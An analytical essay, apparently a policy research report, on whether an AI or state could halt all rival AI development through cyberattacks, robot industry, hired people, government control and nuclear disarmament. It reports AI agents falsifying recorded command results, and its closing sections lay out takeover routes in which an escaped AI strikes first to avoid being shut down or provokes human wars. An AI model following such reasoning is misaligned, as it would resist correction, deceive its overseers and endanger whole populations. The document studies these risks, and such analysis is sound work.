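Most attackers don't have the best models. In November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. They worked faster, more cheaply and more persistently than before, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. Their attacks were easy to detect, and the NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

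This is reassuring about the attacks of autumn 2026, but less so about a stronger attacker. OpenAI's agents did use previously unknown flaws at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. A week after its November findings, the NCSC responded to the Astra results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, in a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (reported in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

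### Whether attack or defence gains more

A defender has to protect every way into a system, because an attacker needs only one. In minutes, AI can find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because defensive systems that act on their own are not yet reliable enough. AI models' safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked their requests because they contained real attack code. The staff had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead.

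But once Hugging Face had a usable model, it analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, work that would usually have taken days. AI had also helped it spot the attack. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. A victim of someone else's AI could not use this kind of monitoring, because it could not read that AI's reasoning.

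Defenders can also search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. The security company Palo Alto Networks, which Epoch AI cites, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Each repair leaves attackers with one fewer flaw to use, and the curl result suggests that well-checked software can begin to run out of easily found flaws.

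Whether attackers or defenders gain more may depend on who gets the best model first. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start of about two months. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI sees the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. If the leading AI is the attacker, its rivals would have to defend themselves with models several months older, and the Astra results suggest how much difference that could make.

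### How long the damage would last

Attackers who break into an AI project's computers can delay the project, steal from it or corrupt its work. Theft helps the thief catch up or stay ahead, but the victim still has its models and can keep improving them.

How long an attack delays a rival depends on how fast the rival can rebuild. Staff can restore deleted files from backups, and an attacker cannot reach a copy on a disconnected drive through the network. But the attacker can break in again. Suppose each break-in stops the rival's work for five weeks, and the attacker then needs five weeks to get back in. The rival works half the time, so it takes a year to finish six months of work. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, this would double the leader's time to act. The rival would probably learn from each attack, though, so later ones would take longer to prepare or do less damage.

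Corruption could delay a rival longer, because the damage continues until somebody notices it. OpenAI's agents falsified the recorded result of a command in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined. All the examples METR found were small tests, but an attacker with this ability might hide its changes to a training run. Staff might then train a faulty model for months, and their recent backups would contain the same fault, though they could return to an older copy once they found the problem.

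A laboratory that expected an attack could disconnect its training computers from the internet. An attacker would then need an insider, infected equipment or some other way to reach them. This protection is imperfect, since Stuxnet reached isolated machines at Natanz. Disconnection would also be inconvenient, and the laboratory could not easily train on rented cloud computers or on fresh data from its users.

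### Attacking every rival at once

A superintelligence could presumably break into any network that GPT-6.2 Astra can, and probably into many that Astra cannot. But the tests and incidents each involved only one or a few networks, and to stop all rival development, a superintelligence would have to disable every serious rival.

Twelve successes in 12 runs do not establish that a model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of only 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. If it had that success rate against each of ten rivals, and the results were independent, it would have about an 8% chance of breaking into all ten. That chance would be 60% at a success rate of 95%, and 90% at 99%. Real laboratories also differ from one another and from AISI's simulation, and they have people watching for attacks.

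The results would not be fully independent, because laboratories use much of the same software. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper from the American policy research centre CSIS, notes that Mythos found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One such flaw might let an AI into many laboratories on the same day. But the first victims might discover the flaw, and the software's maker could then fix it for everyone. Laboratories the AI had not yet reached could disconnect their computers within minutes of a warning, and the AI could not attack a secret project whose network it had never found.

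## The physical means a worldwide ban would need

An AI would have to send people or machines to shut down a laboratory that has disconnected its computers from outside networks, or to search a building for a hidden cluster. It would have to keep making these visits, and keep itself supplied with power, chips and repairs, for as long as the ban lasted.

### What enforcement requires

The table gives rough figures for the people who now do comparable work.

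| Need | People who do similar work | Existing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: finding sites and looking inside them | A few hundred inspectors at the IAEA, for more than 1,300 nuclear sites | Over 1,000 satellites that observe the Earth; smart electricity meters |
| Force that can reach defended sites | About 20 million soldiers and well over 10 million police officers | Bombers, missiles and millions of small drones |
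| Control of chip factories | More than 80,000 employees at TSMC alone | Automated production lines that people maintain |
| Transport | About 1.9 million merchant sailors, plus dockers, drivers and customs officers | Ships, aircraft and lorries that nearly all need crews |
| Power and repairs for the AI | About 76 million energy workers | Power stations, grids and stocks of spare parts |

Remote sensing is the easiest need to meet. The company Planet photographs nearly all the world's land every day and sells the pictures, so an AI could buy them.

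Inspecting buildings would take few people if the owners let them in. Parshall's search for hidden clusters would need about 30,000 visits a year in the United States, which uses about 15% of the world's electricity. Scaled up by electricity use, a worldwide search would need about 200,000 visits a year. If a team of two makes four visits a week for 45 weeks a year, about 2,200 inspectors could do this.

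If the owners refuse, the AI might have to occupy territory by force. The US Army's 2006 manual on fighting insurgencies recommends at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 residents. By that rule, holding Taiwan, which has 23 million people and most of the world's leading chip factories, would take about 470,000. Holding the whole world would take about 164 million, eight times the number of soldiers that exist. The rule is crude, and an AI could manage with fewer if it bombed anyone who refused. But the size of the force depends far more on how many people resist than on how many chips there are.

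To destroy the hardest targets, an AI would need weapons that only a few governments own. Only the B-2 bomber can carry the 13-tonne bombs that hit Fordow, and the United States has about 19 B-2s. Small drones are plentiful, and Ukraine says it made more than two million in 2024. But most have a short range, so somebody has to bring them close to the target.

### The robots that exist

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. Most are bolted to the floor and repeat one task, so an AI could use them to help make things but not to search a building. Employees also far outnumber them. Demaitre (2026), in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*, gives 267 robots per 10,000 employees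 in Western Europe, or about 37 people for each robot, and 131 per 10,000 in Asia.

Mobile robots are more relevant to enforcement. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), but nearly half transport goods. Only about 7,000 were full-size humanoids (human-shaped robots at least 140 centimetres tall), and many humanoids still need a remote human operator. The International Federation of Robotics counted just 3,100 robots sold for search, rescue and security in 2024.

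Humanoid production is growing very fast, but counts vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three for the first half of 2026: 19,100, more than 22,000 and more than 30,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry group put the figure above 40,000 for China alone, but the group did not disclose how it counted.

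Few of these robots do industrial work. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports that more than 60% went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. On the highest counts, companies shipped only about 60,000 humanoids from the start of 2025 to mid-2026. An AI that hijacked all of them would have a force the size of a small country's army, nearly all of it in China, and the owners could disable the robots by removing their batteries.

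The Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs of roughly human ability could defeat people by outnumbering them. An AI can run as many copies of itself as it has chips for, so the argument is plausible for planning, hacking and research. The AI's physical force would still depend on how many robots it had or how many people it could get to work for it.

### The dependence problem

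AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts it depends on, including new chips.

A less extreme attack would cause a milder version of the same problem. Bombing the chip factories would cut off the AI's own supply, and so would a collapse of trade, even if the factories survived. For example, most of the very pure quartz that chipmakers use to melt silicon comes from mines around one small town in North Carolina. When a hurricane briefly closed those mines in 2024, chip factories kept running on their stockpiles, but those would not have lasted for years.

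Without crews, a power grid would probably fail within days or weeks, but chips would last much longer. Suppose an AI seized all 20 million H100-equivalents, needed one million to run itself, and lost 20% of its remaining chips every year. It would still have enough after 13 years, as long as it could power and cool them. An AI that controlled only its own data centres would have few spare chips and so far less time.

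The AI could prepare by learning to run the whole supply chain. An AI Impacts essay replies that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than an AI hiding its goals. One reader objected that the essay overlooks partial remedies an AI would look for. For example, the AI would not need its own chip factory on the first day if it were confident that it could have one before its chips ran out. It could also make a power station's fuel last much longer by disconnecting all other users.

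An AI trying to impose a ban without killing anyone could avoid most of the problem by keeping the factories open and controlling who got the chips. But it would then need tens of thousands of engineers and their suppliers to keep working, and any of them could strike or sabotage the machines.

### Building a robot industry

An AI could instead try to replace human labour. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a loop in which robot factories build more robot factories. It uses two methods to estimate how fast the loop could run, assuming today's machinery and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

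The first method compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing adds about $2.6 trillion of value a year with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it could reproduce that capital in about two years if it made nothing else. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster. The second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A humanoid that cost $100,000 and worked day and night could do work worth $240,000 a year and repay its cost in five months. Having to build new factories quickly lengthens this to one to two years, and free AI labour then roughly halves it.

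Both methods give a doubling time of about a year, although Davidson and Hadshar give "a few years" in one place. They call the work a rough research note. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of industrial robots took about six years.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar figure from official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017. A fully automated economy that reinvested everything could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because Binder had also suggested the first of Davidson and Hadshar's methods to them.

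Binder expects a slower start, with the whole economy taking several years to double for the first time because few of the necessary machines exist. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in two more. Robot production could still rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years, because investors would convert existing factories to make robots.

Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. An AI that started with 100,000 capable humanoids and doubled their number every year would need 7.6 years to have as many robots as the world has soldiers, and 10.7 years to reach the 164 million given by the Army's rule. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, these periods would fall to 4.9 and 5.5 years.

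There are four main objections.

- **Materials.** Robot motors use rare-earth magnets, and China makes about 90% of them. In April 2025 Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot. Binder answers that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much costlier minerals would hardly slow growth, and that oil is the only resource that would really run short. That may be true of a world economy that trades freely, but a suppressor at war with China could lose its magnets overnight.
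- **Energy.** The American grid already lacks the capacity to supply all the AI data centres that companies are building, according to Krugman, in *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?*. Binder's model allows for this, which is partly why its first doubling is slow. Without fossil fuels, the later doubling time would be closer to two years than one.
- **Construction time.** Davidson and Hadshar note that companies have built very ambitious factories in under a year. But TSMC's first Arizona plant took more than three. Davidson and Hadshar concede that a single kind of equipment that is slow to improve could hold back everything else, and chip factories are an obvious candidate.
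- **The robots themselves.** All these estimates assume machines that can do any physical job. Lee, debating with Cotra, thought that going from a good prototype to 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Lee's example was the delivery robots of the company Starship, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still haven't.

I find Lee's objection the most serious, since it applies before the doubling has even begun.

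Even if the robots worked, they would come too late for a short race. A leader whose industry doubled every year would produce only 1.4 times as much as a rival six months behind, and four times as much as one two years behind. The leader would have to hold its rivals back by other means while it built up its industry. Rivals could also build their own robot industries, and some might do it faster. In their podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

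### Working through people

An AI could start much sooner if people did the physical work. In the debate with Lee, Cotra described workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions, so they need no special training. Lee agreed that this could be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people. But they disagreed about how many people would be needed to sustain an AI civilisation. Cotra thought a few thousand might be enough, along with millions of robots. Lee put the number of people in the tens of millions, because somebody has to be at each mine and each telephone pole when a machine fails.

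Davidson and Hadshar estimate that having AI direct workers could raise physical output about tenfold. They attribute roughly a factor of two to better individual work, three to better-run firms and two to office workers moving to manual jobs.

Money would not be the main obstacle. Paying a million people $30,000 each would cost $30 billion a year, less than the New Carlisle data centre. Many of them would not need to know who they worked for. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at air bases, some of which were thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. Several of the drivers apparently didn't know what they were carrying.

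That operation took about 18 months to prepare and worked once. A ban would require operations like it for years, in countries whose police were looking for the organisers. People will read meters or deliver parcels for an unknown employer, but few will storm a guarded data centre for one. The more people the AI hired, the more likely one of them would be to talk. A government that found out could freeze the bank accounts used to pay them.

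### Acting through a government

An AI that advised or controlled a government could use that government's police and inspectors to start enforcing a ban within the country in weeks, and its orders would look like ordinary policy. But it would still depend on officials and soldiers who might disobey, and voters or rivals might remove the leaders it relied on.

Automation could weaken that dependence over time. Binder points out that rulers have always needed citizens to pay taxes and fight, and that a state with robot factories and robot soldiers would not need them for either. An AI might enforce a ban with human police at first and gradually replace them with robots. Once it had done so, people inside the country would find it much harder to stop the AI.

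To enforce the ban abroad, the government would need allies or would have to conquer other countries. A coalition that included both the United States and China could control most of the chip supply and inspect most of the world's data centres. A government acting against either of them would face a nuclear-armed state.

These are rough judgements about the three routes, based on the figures above and on past human campaigns. Nobody has tried any of these routes with an AI in charge.

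| Route | Time before large-scale enforcement | Visibility | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own robot industry | Five to ten years once capable robots exist; decades if Lee is right | High: factories, mines and power stations | High at first, low at the end |
| Hired or deceived people | Months for single operations; a lasting ban may be impossible | Low for small jobs, high for a large force | High: workers, banks and suppliers |
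| A government or coalition | Weeks at home; years abroad | Enforcement is open, but the AI's role may be hidden | High: officials, soldiers and allies |

An AI could combine the routes, for example by building robots under a government's protection, but it would then face the government's enemies as well as its own.

### Self-replicating machines

All these timescales would shrink if an AI could make tiny machines that copied themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed such machines in the 1980s, and in *Nanosystems* (1992) he worked out designs for molecular manufacturing, which would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions. Davidson and Hadshar treat this technology as the last stage of an industrial explosion and argue that smaller things are faster to build. They point out that some bacteria double in hours and fruit flies in days, and suggest that physical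 industry could therefore eventually double in days or weeks.

The idea depends on machines that can copy themselves. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley calculated that one machine placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to assemble a mole of material, which for carbon is 12 grams. If the machine and its copies could each make a new copy every hour, there would be more than 10²⁴ of them after 80 hours, provided they had enough energy and raw materials.

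Smalley thought such machines could not work. He argued that a device that positions atoms is made of atoms too, so its "fingers" would be too fat to fit around the reaction and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied in 2003 that the design had no such fingers, and that ribosomes, the parts of living cells that make proteins, already assemble molecules under instructions. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon.

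The physicist Richard Jones also warned that miniature gears and levers might jam or bend, because at this scale heat keeps everything shaking and surfaces cling together. Living cells work because their soft parts exploit the shaking. Drexler's designs use very stiff, diamond-like parts in a vacuum to limit it. A 2006 review for the US National Academies concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would achieve, and called for experiments. No one has yet built a general-purpose machine of this kind.

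A less ambitious version would use biology, since cells already copy themselves. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* imagined robots bred from something like fruit flies, which would merge into larger bodies and build ordinary factories. Cotra thinks it is hard to rule out a superintelligence finding such a shortcut. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find one, but thinks it might take decades.

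Part of that disagreement is about how much research depends on laboratory work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will give a much larger speedup to fields that rely on reasoning or simulation than to fields that need slow or expensive experiments. An AI could simulate many molecular designs, but the promising ones would have to be built to learn whether they worked. Until the AI had its own robots, people would have to build them. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky answers that the AI could order DNA from commercial suppliers and persuade or pay someone to mix the resulting proteins. Many suppliers screen their orders, but mainly for known pathogens and toxins, so an unfamiliar design might well get through.

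## Whether AI could disarm nuclear-armed states

A government or an AI that wanted to stop all rival AI development would have to deal with nuclear-armed states. A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Such a state can refuse an order to close its AI projects and threaten to devastate the country that gave the order. The United States, China and Russia all have this capability, and the first two have the leading AI developers. Whether one AI system could stop all its rivals therefore depends largely on whether AI could take this capability away. No state has ever tried to destroy another's nuclear arsenal, so the only evidence comes from analysis of forces and technology.

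Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. Rodriguez (2026) interviewed them for the 80,000 Hours podcast in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. Winter-Levy argues that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which side is willing to take more risk. For example, the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the United States has little power over Russia on matters Russia considers vital.

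It is less clear that a country would risk nuclear war for its AI laboratories. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the United States. They conclude that a country that lost the AI race would lose much of its influence abroad but could still defend its own territory. By that reasoning, deterrence protects laboratories well against invasion or open bombing but poorly against untraceable sabotage. But if a government expected to eventually lose its nuclear deterrent by giving up AI, it would have reason to treat an order to close its laboratories as a threat to its survival.

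Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to remove a state's second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy all the state's nuclear weapons at once, cut the links that carry the order to launch them, or build missile defences that stop whatever the state launches. They doubt that AI would make any leader confident enough to rely on any of these.

### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so searchers mostly have to listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another.

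AI might detect submarines by combining faint signals from many instruments, including sonar, magnetic sensors that respond to a steel hull, and satellite radar that might pick up a wake on the surface. AI could also steer fleets of underwater drones, but most drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing themselves. The targeted state can also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys.

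Specialists in ocean detection mostly agree with Winter-Levy. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Setting equipment to pick up fainter signals also produces more false alarms, and better software cannot remove that trade-off. New sensors are easier to install and maintain near home, so they would protect Chinese and Russian submarines, which patrol close to their own coasts, before they helped the United States hunt them. The United States also had 50 attack submarines for this hunt in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

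Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. According to a summary of the article, it covers quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improves detection, and only gradually. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) calculates that warming water is shortening the range for detecting submarines by sound in most of the areas it covers.

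Others think submarines may become easier to find. Asia Times reports a forecast by the engineer David Stupples that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, and describes Chinese publications claiming that a new detection system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London replied that such detection would take many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on each target.

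For parts of the Cold War, the American navy tracked Soviet submarines well because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt, but it eventually built quieter submarines and kept them nearer home. A breakthrough could make submarines trackable again for a time.

However, an attacker would need to find every submarine, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure. A 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines gives only about a 60% chance of finding them all, if the results are independent. To have a 95% chance of finding all ten, the attacker would need a 99.5% chance of finding each one. A surprise attack would be more likely to succeed, because most submarines are in port in peacetime. If only three of the ten were at sea, a 95% chance of finding each would give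 an 86% chance of finding all three. But the results would probably not be independent. A decoy that worked once would probably work again, so an attacker that missed one submarine might well miss several.

### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large lorries, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting. Finding these is a more promising task for AI. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so AI would have plenty of pictures to train on. It would only have to narrow the search to an area small enough for the attacker to bombard entirely with nuclear warheads.

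Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, objects that a launcher will have moved by the time a weapon arrives. A lorry carrying a launcher at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres of its starting point after a ten-minute missile flight, an area of about 140 square kilometres. After 30 minutes the area is nine times as large, although roads and terrain would rule out much of it. The defender can make the search harder still with faster lorries, more netting and dummy launchers, none of which requires advanced AI.

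### Command networks

An attacker that could stop the order to retaliate would not have to find every weapon. But the order would be hard to stop, because the American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. AI would not make those bunkers easier to destroy.

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. The attacker could not rehearse on the real network, because the victim might mistake a failed test for the start of a war. It would have to practise on a model built from what its spies had learned. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons are not connected to a network and can work with 1950s technology, so an AI could not hack them directly. It might still be able to attack the systems that transmit launch orders.

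Even a successful attack on these systems might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to fire if Britain is destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if its leaders were dead. A delay would still help an attacker hunting for the remaining weapons.

### Interceptors

With good missile defences, an attacker could afford to miss some weapons. Suppose the victim has 1,500 warheads, roughly as many as Russia or the United States keeps ready for long-range use, and a first strike destroys 95% of them. The victim still has

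1,500 × 0.05 = 75 warheads,

enough to hit 75 cities. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of stopping a warhead. If it fired each at a different warhead, it would stop about 24 of the 75, and 51 would get through.

If interceptors failed independently, firing nine at the same warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to 1 − 0.45⁹, or about 99.9%. An attacker that did this for all 75 warheads would need 675 interceptors and would have about a 94% chance of stopping every warhead. If each warhead travelled with nine convincing decoys, the attacker would need 6,750 interceptors.

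Decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors, and missiles can come from unexpected directions. A state could also smuggle a bomb in by land or send one by sea, as Russia plans to do with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo it is developing. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering a missile defense system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

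Strategists disagree about whether a defence has to be perfect. Most academics think that if even a tenth of a large arsenal got through, the attacker would have gained nothing worthwhile. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. People who hold this view might find AI useful long before it could guarantee victory without losses. Better technology cannot settle the dispute, because it is about what losses leaders would accept.

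### The argument from cost

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks deterrence has lasted because disarming a rival is expensive, not because it is physically impossible. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker must achieve together.

| Requirement | How the attacker might meet it | What the defender could do |
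|---|---|---|
| Prevent a launch before the first warheads land | Missiles fired from near the coast that arrive in about 10 minutes; hacking to confuse the warning systems | Stay on higher alert; let more officers order a launch |
| Destroy the submarines | Radar and laser satellites; drones that follow each submarine | Go deeper or slower; use decoys |
| Destroy the mobile launchers | The same radar satellites | Use netting, tunnels and dummy launchers |
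| Destroy the silos | More accurate missiles | Build more silos |
| Stop the surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit | Fire many missiles at once; use other means of delivery |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear weapons | Small, accurate warheads that kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions | Little |

Pimpale compares the two sides using the *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio is ten to one and missile defence is a losing strategy. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the ratio would be one to ten. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because desk work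 accounts for much of the cost of aerospace products.

The published accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, support only part of this. Research and development take 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21% to 22%. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to make production much cheaper. Pimpale thinks it could, because engineering and testing account for most of the price of many components. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

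Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the price of a ground-based interceptor could fall from $70 million to about $3 million. The 675 interceptors in the example would then cost about $2 billion instead of $47 billion. Their silos, which cost $21 million each today, would become the larger expense unless several interceptors shared one.

The essay also proposes putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion, half for manufacturing and half for launches. This is the weakest of the estimates. At today's prices the launches alone would cost $160 billion, and the saving would come from bigger reusable rockets, not from AI. Most of the interceptors would also be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Pimpale assumes that 10,000 are needed to stop one missile, so 100,000 would stop ten fired from the same place, and one submarine carries 10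 to 20.

Pimpale and Sanchez disagree about whether satellites could help find submarines. Pimpale thinks that radar could reveal wakes and that lasers could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, while Sanchez finds no real improvement from space-based sensors. Pimpale accepts that neither method works through sea ice, that lasers cannot penetrate cloud, and that wakes are hard to detect when a submarine is deep or slow. Combining several methods might still detect submarines that any single method would miss.

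Better accuracy is more plausible, since it depends largely on software. A missile that lands within about 50 metres of a silo can destroy it with a 5-kiloton warhead, and one that lands within 10 to 15 metres needs only 0.3 kilotons. Smaller explosions would spread far less fallout, which would make a strike easier for leaders to consider. Better accuracy would not help them find submarines, however.

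### Whether the lead would last long enough

Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. Missile defence alone would take three to five years. AI might reach the necessary level well before the mid-2030s, but the country would still have to build and launch the hardware. Pimpale mainly doubts this stage because mass production depends on skills that nobody has written down, large satellite fleets are impossible to hide, and one leak during months of military preparation could put the victim on full alert.

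Leading AI developers are now only months ahead of their followers, but a country that wanted to disarm China to stop Chinese AI would first have to stay well ahead of Chinese AI for several years. In that time China could build more missiles, try to sabotage its rival's AI, or use its own AI to find countermeasures. Lalwani cites work by Edward Geist of RAND suggesting that AI could improve military deception as much as detection.

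A very fast takeoff might leave no time for any of this. Winter-Levy thinks the greatest danger would come from AI that helped a state make better use of intelligence it already had, because other countries would see no new satellites or interceptors and might not realize anything had changed. The specialists' forecasts are also least useful here, because they cover known kinds of sensors and not whatever a superintelligence might invent. But nobody could test a disarming strike in advance. Lalwani asks whether an American president would trust an AI enough to attack if it claimed to know where all of China's weapons were. The United States did not attack even during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949.

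*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that assumes very fast progress, concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give states time, which helps only those with AI of their own. It judges that the United States probably could not disarm China, which could keep improving its deterrent. Russia has many more warheads but almost no AI industry, so its economy might fall so far behind that the state eventually collapses, as the Soviet Union did. The smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm or pressure because they have fewer weapons and depend more on trade.

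The same essay describes a way around deterrence without a disarming strike. A leader could make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war, and use AI to persuade the other side's officials to accept them. The leader might ask first for inspections, then for a limit on training runs, and only later for the laboratories to close. But nobody knows which demand would provoke a nuclear response. Officials with trustworthy AI advisers of their own would also be harder to manipulate.

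A campaign that failed to disarm anyone could still cause a nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened states to give more officers the power to launch, or to build systems that fire automatically. Horowitz thinks states less confident in their second strike are more likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces. These measures would make retaliation more certain, but also make an accidental launch more likely.

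### When the attacker is an AI

Most of this analysis assumes that the attacker is a state. An AI acting alone would have no missiles or submarines. It could try to hack command networks, which might only delay retaliation, or it could take control of a government that had nuclear forces. In the second case, it would face the same technical problems as any other attacker, but it might weigh the risks differently.

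Nuclear deterrence works mainly by threatening cities, and an AI may not care about cities. One reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that an AI could accept losing 99% of its own side if it destroyed the enemy completely, because the surviving copies could restore the rest from backups. The author agreed that an attacker that can rebuild itself needs a smaller advantage before it will strike. How much smaller depends on how easily others can threaten the things it values.

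An AI that still depended on the human economy would be vulnerable to nuclear attack, since the largest data centres have no protection against a blast. The 75 warheads in the example could destroy a large share of them, along with leading chip factories and power stations. A copy of the AI in a bunker might survive with a generator and a few thousand chips, but the AI would lose most of its computing power and much of the industry that could replace it.

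States trying to deter an AI with nuclear weapons would have to target what it needs, some of which might be on their own territory or in neutral countries. They could also threaten its electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions. Threats that rely on fallout would work only while the AI needed human workers. An AI with its own robot industry, spread over many hidden sites, would be much harder to deter.

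An AI might also accept odds that a government would refuse. A government that is safe today has little reason to start a nuclear war if it has only a 60% chance of finding every enemy submarine. But an AI that expects its rivals to shut it down, and gives itself a 30% chance of surviving if it waits, might attack if a strike raised that chance to 60%. An AI that felt secure would do better to wait until a strike was more likely to succeed.

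A country that was attacked might not know whom to retaliate against. Pimpale points out that it may be unclear who launched a missile from a submarine, and that retaliating against the wrong country would invite a second attack. If one country were far ahead in AI, others would probably suspect it first. But an AI might be running in several countries without their governments' knowledge. A threat to destroy Washington would give the American government a strong reason to keep control of any AI on its territory, but might not restrain an AI that had already escaped. Such an AI could disguise its attack so that its human enemies fought one another, although that war might destroy the power stations and factories the AI depended on.

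## How governments might respond to an AI campaign against its rivals

Governments could try to stop such a campaign before it began by sabotaging the project that was building the AI. If they failed, they would have to fight an AI that was already attacking laboratories. Strategists have written a good deal about the first case. Work on the second consists of a few exercises and studies of AI that has escaped human control, but they don't consider an AI that aims to stop other AIs.

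### The threat of sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of a superintelligence. States would threaten to sabotage any project that came close, and fear of sabotage would discourage all of them from trying.

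A state would first spy on the rival project. It could then escalate by sabotaging the project covertly, attacking its computers openly and, as a last resort, bombing its data centres.

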